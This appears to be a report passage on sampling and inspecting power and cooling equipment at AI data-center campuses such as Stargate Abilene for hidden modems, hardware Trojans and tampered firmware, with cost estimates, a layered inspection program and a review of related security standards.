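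An owner doesn't know k, so must choose a value to plan for. Nuclear inspectors choose it according to the harm they want to prevent. As *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains, the International Atomic Energy Agency calculates its chance of finding at least one defective item, assuming there are enough defective items to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. A data center owner could base k on how many altered units it would take to cause a serious outage. If a cooling plant can lose nine pumps without overheating, ten may be a sensible value for drives that can only stop their own motors. For a UPS controller that can cut power to a whole hall, or a drive whose modem gives access to the control network, k is one.

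Destroying the sample can also raise the possible share of defective units among those that remain, as Darby (2010) describes in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, a study of nuclear weapons testing at Sandia National Laboratories. If a laboratory tests 37 of 100 units and finds nothing wrong, it can say with 90% confidence that the original 100 included no more than five defective units. But if there were five, all of them are among the 63 that remain, so the possible share of defective units has risen from 5% to nearly 8%. In the extreme case, an owner who destroys 950 sound drives in search of one altered drive is left with 50 drives, including the altered one if it exists.

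### Independent misses and shared blind spots

Inspectors can also overlook an alteration in a unit they have opened. One inspector may skip a chip that another looks up in a data sheet. Suppose all 1,000 drives contain the alteration and each teardown independently has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that n teardowns all miss it is 0.5ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of five teardowns finds it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US meat inspection agency FSIS, uses a formula of the same form, 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the share of products that break the rules.

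This calculation is wrong if the teardowns share a blind spot. If a chip has a convincing false part number and the inspectors only read part numbers, the fifth teardown will miss it just as the first did. Similarly, photographing more chips in the same way won't distinguish the chip cells that Dorschel and colleagues found to look alike under an electron microscope.

An estimate of "50%" can therefore mean that each teardown has an independent 50% chance of finding the change, or that there is a 50% chance that the method can reveal this sort of change at all. In the second case, 500 teardowns are no better than one. Real cases are probably a mixture. If there is an 80% chance that the method works on a particular change, and each teardown then has an independent 50% chance of finding it, five teardowns have about a 78% chance of success, and no number of teardowns can raise that above 80%.

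After a few teardowns that find nothing suspicious, an owner usually learns more by changing the method than by opening another unit the same way. A different team could read out the firmware, X-ray a sealed module or run the drive in a shielded chamber with a test base station.

The chance that a teardown misses an alteration matters even more when few units are altered. If one of 1,000 drives is altered and a teardown has a 50% chance of detecting the change, opening every drive still gives only a 50% chance of finding it. If 100 of the drives are altered, the owner needs nearly 60 teardowns for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 29 if teardowns never missed a change.

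The value of a clean result also depends on how likely the alteration was beforehand. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the manufacturer put a hidden modem in every drive. Five clean teardowns, each with an independent 50% chance of finding the modem, reduce that to about 0.03%. If the 1% chance is instead that someone altered a single drive out of 1,000, twenty clean teardowns, even perfect ones, reduce it only to 0.98%. Clean samples are therefore strong evidence against a factory-wide alteration that the method can detect, but almost no evidence against a targeted one.

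### Choosing the units

All these figures assume a random sample. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, wrote its *Guideline for Sampling in the Commercial-Grade Item Acceptance Process* (1999) for nuclear plants that buy ordinary commercial parts. It says that every item in the group must have an equal chance of selection. If the supplier chooses the unit, or learns which serial numbers the laboratory wants before shipping, the formula no longer applies.

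The owner should wait until the delivery has arrived, list every serial number and use a random number generator to choose which drives to inspect. The US federal sampling rules, *7 CFR Part 43*, warn that a haphazard choice is generally not enough to guarantee randomness. For example, if the owner just takes a few drives from the nearest pallet, they may all have come on one truck.

The list also has to include units that are hard to reach. If an integrator has already built 300 of the drives into sealed pump packages and the inspector leaves them out, the result covers only the other 700. The inspector can also open drives with broken seals or strange labels, but these should not replace any of the randomly chosen units.

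A sample drawn on the day of delivery can reveal changes made at the factory, in a warehouse or during shipping, but not those made by an installer a month later. Sampling later covers more of each unit's history, but the owner then has to take working equipment out of service.

### Mixed batches, board revisions and spares

A delivery of 1,000 drives with the same model number may contain several versions. Suppose 900 have one revision of the communication board and 100 have a newer one, and every newer board includes an undocumented radio. If an inspector opens five drives chosen at random, there is a 59% chance that none has the newer board. If the inspector first sorts the drives by board revision and opens one of each, two teardowns are certain to include the newer board.

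The groups should reflect anything that could change the hardware, such as the factory, production date, board revision and distributor. The label may not show all of these, as with the two units of one product whose parts lists differed by a whole circuit board. A supplier's parts list for each production batch would help an owner form the groups, as would photographs of the boards taken with the cabinet door open.

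EPRI's guideline makes the same distinction for destructive tests. Under the guideline, a sample of one is normally enough if all the items come from one traceable production batch. If the items come from one manufacturer but the batches are unknown, it recommends testing seven from a group of 631 to 1,270. It advises buyers to avoid mixing manufacturers, but if a group is mixed, it recommends testing 16 from any group of more than 225.

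These numbers are reasonable for the problem EPRI had in mind. If a batch of steel is too soft, most of the bolts made from it will be too. But when someone alters a single drive for one customer, the rest of the batch is still uniform, so the traceability that justifies a sample of one gives no protection. If 100 drives out of 1,000 have been altered, seven teardowns have about a 52% chance of including at least one of them. If only one has been altered, the chance is 0.7%. EPRI also treats sampling as only one of several checks, alongside assessments of the manufacturer and tests after installation.

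Spares bought later were not in the original delivery, so the original inspection result doesn't cover them. They also tend to arrive in small lots, where a larger share of the units must be opened. If one drive in a delivery of ten has been altered, opening nine gives only a 90% chance of including it, so an inspector who wants a 95% chance has to open all ten. An owner could avoid some of this by ordering several years' spares with the original equipment, sampling from all of it together and storing the spares under seal. That works less well for batteries and other parts that age on the shelf.

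EPRI suggests inspecting more, or even all, of the items that a supplier has repaired or replaced after a failed test. A drive that comes back from the manufacturer with a new control board deserves similar treatment. The owner knows which drive was sent away and can inspect it without sampling.

### Sampling plans for counterfeit parts

The electronics industry already has standards for sampling suspicious parts. The best known, AS6171, sets out how laboratories should test for counterfeits. According to SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), it applies when a buyer decides to use parts that can't be traced to the original manufacturer or that come from a broker or independent distributor.

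PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessing laboratories, explains that the standard takes its sample sizes from a US military specification for microchips. The standard has one plan for lots of more than 200 parts and another for smaller lots, and neither allows any failures. If the laboratory finds one counterfeit, it stops testing, and the customer decides whether to resume with a larger sample or test every part.

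*LTPD*, from the semiconductor reference site EESemi, reproduces an older military table of sample sizes. To have 90% confidence of rejecting a lot with 10% bad parts, a buyer has to test 22 parts. The number rises to 45 if 5% are bad, and to 76 if 3% are. If only one part in a lot of 1,000 is bad, a sample of 45 has just a 4.5% chance of including it.

Inspecting a moderate sample is probably enough to detect fraud. Counterfeiters profit from each fake, so they have a reason to sell many, and the sample will usually include one. Someone who wants access to a particular data center may need only one altered controller, which a sample could miss.

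The tests also have different targets. In the presentation *SAE AS6171*, Azarian (2022), chair of the committee responsible for the standard, lists recycled, re-marked, overproduced, defective and cloned parts, and parts sold with forged documents, among the parts the standard covers. It did not yet cover "tampered" parts, which someone has deliberately altered to behave differently or do something in secret. The committee was developing methods for these and planned to add them in a later release, along with methods for whole assemblies. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), the companion document for evaluating sets of tests, also excludes tampered devices.

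For moderate-risk parts, Azarian gives a target confidence of 65%, averaged over the counterfeit defects that the tests look for, such as damaged terminals or missing internal wires. A certificate under the standard therefore does not mean that the tests had a 65% chance of finding a hardware Trojan.

AS6171 is also easier for a drive manufacturer to use than for a data center owner, because the manufacturer handles loose chips before soldering them to a board. An owner could require its suppliers to use AS6171 to test any chips they buy from brokers, and to follow SAE International's *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025), which covers how companies that buy and assemble parts should avoid counterfeits. This would reduce the risk of a fake current-measurement chip in a pump drive, but not the risk that somebody adds a modem to the finished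 drive in a warehouse.

In the sample AS6171 test plan that Azarian presents, the laboratory gives every part in the lot a general visual inspection and examines a sample in more detail. This approach would suit an owner well, who could have an electrician photograph the inside of every drive during installation, before connecting the power, and compare the pictures with those of a drive that a laboratory has taken apart. The photographs would miss a re-marked chip or a radio inside a processor, but they could show an added module in plain view even if only one drive in 1,000 had it. A sample of 20 teardowns would miss such a module 98% of the time.

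## What can these methods achieve across a gigawatt campus?

A gigawatt campus has far more equipment than anyone could take apart, but most of it is copies of a few dozen models. How much inspection can achieve depends on the number of units and the number of models. Public records on OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, are detailed enough for a rough count.

### An inventory of Stargate Abilene

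Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026, estimates that all eight buildings are operating. Each has 103 megawatts of computing equipment, for a total of 824 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a site's full demand is typically about 1.3 times its computing load, which would put Abilene at about 1.07 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects 1.2 gigawatts.

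The largest machines show up in permits and satellite images. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) reports that the developers have built 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators. According to the energy analytics firm Cleanview, permit documents list five GE Vernova turbines alongside a Solar Titan model, with a combined capacity of 360 megawatts. A close-up image in Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows a row of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each.

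Nobody appears to have published a count of the smaller equipment. The estimates in the table are based on typical equipment sizes, not on Abilene's design documents.

| Equipment | Units | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 10 | Permits |
| Backup diesel generators | 62 | Permits |
| Chillers | 550 | Estimate: 1.75 MW of cooling each, plus about 80 spares |
| UPS units | 660 | Estimate: 1.5 MW each, plus 20% spare capacity |
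| Battery cabinets | 3,300 | Estimate: five per UPS |
| Variable-frequency drives | 3,300 | Estimate: six per chiller, including those for pumps and indoor fans |
| Separate controllers | 2,000 | Estimate: 250 per building |
| Relays, power meters and networked sensors | 10,000 | Estimate: 1,250 per building |

The total is about 20,000 units, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Half of the units are relays, meters and sensors, which are the hardest to estimate. The chillers would have about 13,200 outdoor fans, and if each fan motor has its own speed control, the campus has five times as many drives as the table shows.

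The UPS figure may be too high. If the diesel generators produce 3 megawatts each, they and the turbines could supply only about 546 megawatts, roughly half the campus's demand. Some of the computers may therefore have no long-term backup, and perhaps no full-size UPS either.

The count also depends on design choices. A data center outside San Antonio received a permit for 206 gas generators totaling 519 megawatts, according to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026). That is 20 times the number of turbines at Abilene, and each generator has its own controller. But if the generators are identical, an inspector has only one model to study.

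### Three of each model, or everything

A campus like Abilene might have about 60 models of facility equipment, which is also an estimate. A teardown might take 80 hours on average, although no published source seems to give a figure. The earlier estimates were 32 hours to open a drive and identify its main parts, and another 160 to trace its circuits and analyze its firmware. If inspectors open three units of a model and do the longer analysis on only one, the average is about 85 hours per unit.

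| | Three units of each model | Every unit |
|---|---|---|
| Teardowns | 180 | 20,000 |
| Hours | 14,400 | 1.6 million |
| Person-years, at 1,800 hours each | 8 | About 890 |
| Labor cost, at $250 an hour | $3.6 million | $400 million |

Opening everything would add $400 million, or about 1.3%, to the capital cost of the campus, which Epoch AI puts at $31.2 billion. The bigger obstacles are that the owner would have no equipment left to run and that there probably aren't hundreds of qualified specialists available.

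If every unit of a model was altered at the factory, three teardowns are certain to include an altered unit. If someone altered only 100 units of a 1,000-unit model, the chance falls to 27%, and if they altered only one, it falls to 0.3%.

Nobody would destroy a gas turbine or a large UPS for this purpose, but an inspector can remove the control boards from one machine, examine them and install new ones, or buy a spare set and examine that. A spare set is cheaper, but it may have come through a different warehouse from the boards in the machine, so examining it reveals less about whether those boards were tampered with during shipping.

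### Ranking equipment by the harm it could do

Giving every model three teardowns spends as much effort on a temperature sensor as on a UPS. In *Electrotech Moneyball*, Benich, Stewart and Krejsa argue against such uniformity in American energy policy. They sort equipment into three tiers, with tight domestic control for the most consequential technology, allied suppliers for the next tier and worldwide purchasing for commodity hardware. Their main test is how "smart" a component is and how far its connections reach, so a system that manages thousands of battery cells ranks high and a single cell ranks low.

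This is a sensible starting point, but nearly every machine in a pump room contains a processor, so a campus owner needs a finer ranking. The owner can estimate how much computing load would stop if someone misused one unit, and how much would stop if someone misused every unit of that model at once. The values below use the estimates for Abilene and assume that the substation has five large transformers.

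| Equipment | One unit | Every unit of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Networked sensor | One false reading, which other sensors may contradict | Controllers act on false data across the site |
| Pump drive | Usually nothing, if a standby pump starts | Cooling stops wherever the owner used that model |
| Backup generator | 3 MW of backup, missed only when the grid fails | No diesel backup |
| Chiller | 1.75 MW of cooling, which a spare can replace | Up to 824 MW of computers overheat |
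| UPS | Up to 1.5 MW of computers lose power | Up to 824 MW stops at once, which could disturb the grid |
| Controller for one building's cooling | Up to 103 MW | Up to 824 MW |
| Substation relay | About 200 MW, until operators reroute the supply | The whole campus |

The equipment in the two columns needs different kinds of inspection. The owner should check every relay and controller that could do great harm on its own, which is feasible because the campus may have only about 100 of them. Equipment like the UPS is dangerous mainly when many units act together, so it makes more sense to study a few units very thoroughly. Song and colleagues report that attacks on power converters spread through racks and the wider system faster than attacks on data center management software, which is a reason to rank converters near the top.

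An owner who ranks equipment only by the load it can switch off would overlook repair time. A relay that disconnects 200 megawatts for six hours causes a loss of 50 megawatt-days of computing, about as much as the 45 lost when a UPS takes a month to replace. If a relay fails to disconnect a faulty transformer and the transformer burns out, the loss could be 73,000 megawatt-days over a year.

An intruder could use a drive or sensor to reach the building's controller if both are on the same network, so the drive or sensor should have the same rank as the controller until the owner puts them on separate networks.

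### A layered program

A practical program would combine the three teardowns per model with cheaper checks that cover more units. All the quantities here are assumptions, chosen to show the scale of the work.

| Layer | Work in the first year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teardowns | Three units of each of 60 models, 80 hours each | 14,400 |
| Photographs at installation | 10,000 open cabinets, 20 minutes each | 3,300 |
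| X-rays of control boards | 300 random units and 100 top-ranked ones, 8 hours each | 3,200 |
| Radio monitoring | 60 alarms a day, 10 minutes each | 3,650 |
| Verified parts lists | 15 top-ranked models, 80 hours each | 1,200 |
| Spares and service visits | 1,000 checks, one hour each | 1,000 |

This comes to about 27,000 hours, or 15 person-years, and about $6.7 million in labor. Sensors, X-ray equipment and destroyed units would add to that, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of the campus.

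The teardowns have to come first because the other layers depend on them. Electricians compare their installation photographs with pictures from the teardowns, and the owner can use the teardowns to verify a supplier's parts list. Each new board revision needs at least one more teardown, which takes another 80 hours.

Inspectors X-ray a random sample of units to look for changes that the photographs can't show, such as a chip under a resin cover. If 1% of the campus's units are altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors should remove the board, X-ray it and check its firmware again before reinstalling it. With a sealed sensor, it is easier to keep the unit and install a replacement.

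Radio monitoring and service checks take about 4,650 hours every year. A technician who replaces a board should record the firmware's hash and leave no communication card behind without approval. Visiting technicians also carry laptops that can change firmware, so the owner's staff should compare the hash before and after each visit. This work is tedious, and staff would probably neglect it before any other part of the program.

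### Five alterations

The table compares the layered program with opening every unit. It assumes a model with 1,000 units on the campus.

| Alteration | Layered program | Opening every unit |
|---|---|---|
| The factory adds a modem to every unit | Almost certain to find a separate module; should find a radio inside a processor if the inspector reads the data sheet | Same result, at far greater cost |
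| A batch of 100 units has an extra part | Very likely if the part is visible in photographs; otherwise 27% from random teardowns, or near certainty if the batch has its own board revision | Very likely |
| One targeted unit has a modem | Good chance if the modem is in plain view or transmits; poor if it is concealed and dormant | Likely, but no equipment remains in service |
| A chip contains a hardware Trojan | Poor | Poor, without microscopes and the chip's original layout |
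| Firmware is harmful | Fair if a few units differ from the rest; poor if the manufacturer sent the same signed version to everyone | Fair, but no protection against a later update |

The layered program does well against the first two alterations and has some chance against the third. More teardowns of the same kind would hardly help against the last two, so the extra 875 person-years would mostly improve the chance of finding a well-hidden part in a single unit.

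*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, is more pessimistic. It says that screening hardware helps but is "not adequate" against a well-resourced attacker that controls much of the supply chain, as China does. A former intelligence official told Gladstone that the only guaranteed defense is to control everything from mining to final assembly. The supporting details are redacted, so outsiders can't judge them, but the general point is consistent with the weak results for chips and firmware. Screening is still useful, because a method that reliably finds added modems forces an attacker to use something more difficult.

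### Limiting the harm without finding the part

Some measures reduce the damage a rogue component can do even if no inspector finds it. They also help against ordinary faults and intruders who use documented connections.

Benich and colleagues describe a December 2025 attack in which Russian state-directed hackers targeted more than 30 energy facilities in Poland. The attackers went after remote terminals, operator screens, controllers and the private network connections used for remote management. Benich and colleagues mention no hidden part, so a teardown program would probably not have stopped the attack, but better separation of the control networks might have contained it. They think undocumented radios are more likely to result from poor inventory management than from deliberate spying, but still consider them dangerous because a state could exploit them in a crisis.

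*Removing communication cards* is the simplest measure. If a technician needs half an hour per machine, clearing 5,000 machines takes 2,500 hours. The owner loses remote diagnosis and perhaps some warranty support, so it may want to keep a few wired connections that staff switch on only during service visits. Removal doesn't work for radios that are built into the main processor or that nobody has noticed.

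Hardwired protection should use only devices without firmware, which excludes many modern protective relays because they are programmable. A mechanical thermostat, for example, can start a standby pump when the water gets too hot, whatever the controller commands, and a pressure valve can protect a pipe. These devices are good at preventing permanent damage, the most expensive outcome in the ranking. They are less effective at keeping computers running, because a thermostat can't restore power after a UPS shuts down. For that, the owner needs a manual UPS bypass switch and staff who have practiced using it.

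Separate control networks limit how far an intruder can get. If each of Abilene's eight buildings has its own network with no path to the others, a modem in one pump drive can give access to at most 103 megawatts of computing load. Each building can still send temperatures to a central control room through a device that physically allows data to flow only outward. Separation doesn't protect the machine that contains the modem, and it fails if all eight networks accept commands from the same maintenance laptop.

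Using *several suppliers* makes it less likely that one manufacturer can stop the whole campus. Suppose each pump-drive supplier has an independent 2% chance of shipping a harmful alteration. With one supplier, the owner has a 2% chance of losing every pump. With two equal suppliers, the chance of losing every pump falls to 0.04%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to nearly 4%. The expected number of pumps lost is the same, so mixing suppliers helps only if the campus can run on half its pumps or if losing them all is much more than twice as bad as losing half. Both are often true, but the owner also has to inspect more models. If 20 models have a second source, the extra teardowns take 4,800 hours.

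Two brands can also share a weakness. Benich and colleagues report that Chinese vendors controlled as much as 90% of the market for cellular modules in connected devices in 2025, so a German drive and a Japanese drive may contain the same module.

An owner can mix suppliers more easily for some products than for others. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid Federal Investments Digitization and Supply Chain Strategy* (2026) says Chinese manufacturers produce 70–90% of essential grid components, including inverters, batteries and control systems. Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026) gives US import shares by value, which are more useful to an American buyer. China supplied 50% of lithium-ion battery imports in the year to June 2026, compared with 15% from South Korea and 13% from Japan, but it supplied 3% of transformer imports. These figures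 show where the finished product came from, but not who made the electronics inside.

If an owner could take only one set of measures at first, separating networks and removing unneeded cards would probably reduce more risk per hour of work than teardowns. These measures protect against all five alterations to some degree. But they can leave open a connection the owner doesn't know about, so the first few teardowns are still very valuable.

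### What security proposals ask for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed public proposal. Security Level 5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state institutions, which the draft compares to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft proposes physically inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, and suggests methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. It also proposes keeping an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical their products are, using several suppliers where feasible, and including contract terms that extend to subcontractors.

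These requirements resemble the layered program, but the draft gives no sample sizes, hours or costs. In its most specific acceptance test, Thiergart and colleagues want owners to test a sample of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, to confirm that their security features work. The draft gives much less detail on power and cooling equipment and lets the owner decide which components count as critical.

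Its strictest radio rules apply to "Red Zones", the shielded areas that hold systems with access to protected AI models. All equipment there must use wired connections, and staff must remove or disable any wireless functions. Some server racks also need shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, which should block practically any cellular modem inside. Outdoor chillers and generators would normally be outside these areas, even though shutting them down could stop the computers inside.

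Other proposals leave facility equipment for later. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the computing environment but leaves power and cooling controls and the supply chain to a related initiative. NIST held sessions on facility controls and supply chains at a July workshop, according to its agenda (NIST, 2026). The draft is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST guidance often ends up in government contracts. Any inspection guidance from the related initiative could therefore matter a great deal to suppliers.

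The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that none of the main security standards it surveys was designed for AI training sites. It says physical security and facility controls matter more when the attacker is a state, and recommends adding AI-specific requirements to existing government standards. TIA, a telecommunications trade association, promotes its own SCS 9001 standard as a way to manage suppliers of power systems and cooling controls as well as servers. The standard checks whether suppliers have documented and verified their processes, so a certificate would be reasonable to request but wouldn't show that anyone had opened a drive to inspect it.

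Another approach is to build a simpler data center. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, outline a special-purpose design with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight restrictions on what enters the building. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says such a site is possible with proven technology, but recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the restrictions limit its general use. The design would suit a small site that runs a finished model better than a gigawatt campus that changes constantly.

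### What schedules and shortages allow

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's first building took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, and that the remaining seven followed over the next 13 months. During those 13 months, an average of about 300 units of facility equipment would have gone into service each week.

The cheaper layers fit this schedule. The first building had its chillers in place by late June 2025 and was fully operating around late September. Two electricians could photograph its roughly 1,250 cabinets in about five weeks, and the first radio sweep would also fit between those dates.

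The teardowns take longer. A team of ten would need nearly ten months to examine all 60 models, so it would have to start when the owner places the orders, using early production units. If it starts with the first deliveries, most results will arrive after the first building is running. The owner could still use them to protect the later buildings, which will probably use many of the same models, if the contract lets it refuse further units.

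Delays are expensive enough to create pressure to skip inspections. Epoch AI values each building and its computers at $3.9 billion. Spread over an assumed five-year life, that is about $2.1 million a day, so delaying one building by just over three days costs as much as the program's labor for the first year. An inspection plan is more likely to be carried out if it runs alongside construction and stops work only when inspectors find something serious.

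Shortages make it harder to reject equipment that fails inspection. Before 2020, a buyer could expect a transformer in eight to ten weeks, according to Benich and colleagues, but the wait now exceeds a year. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* puts the wait at up to five years for the largest units, and says equipment and power problems threaten about 40% of planned US data center capacity. The coalition campaigns for trade protection, but others report similar shortages. Popular Information found that xAI, in its rush to catch up with competitors, appears to have relied on Chinese-made transformers.

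An owner who finds an unexplained modem in a scarce machine will therefore usually want to repair the machine rather than return it. This is often possible because the suspicious part is rarely the scarce one. A transformer's iron and copper may take years to replace, but another company can supply its small temperature monitor. Owners can prepare by ordering spare control boards in advance, ideally from a second source. Batteries are harder to deal with because the boards that monitor the cells usually come with them, and Rystad Energy sees no other country that could replace China's volume.

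Owners of existing campuses can still adopt much of the program. They can add radio sensors, remove communication cards and separate control networks during planned maintenance. Gladstone argues that they probably can't retrofit a finished data center to the highest security level, which is plausible for shielding built into the walls. Abilene's developers have asked for permission to add 41 turbines and 18 diesel generators. Each will come with its own controllers and probably a service modem, and the best time to agree on inspection rights is before the developers sign the orders.
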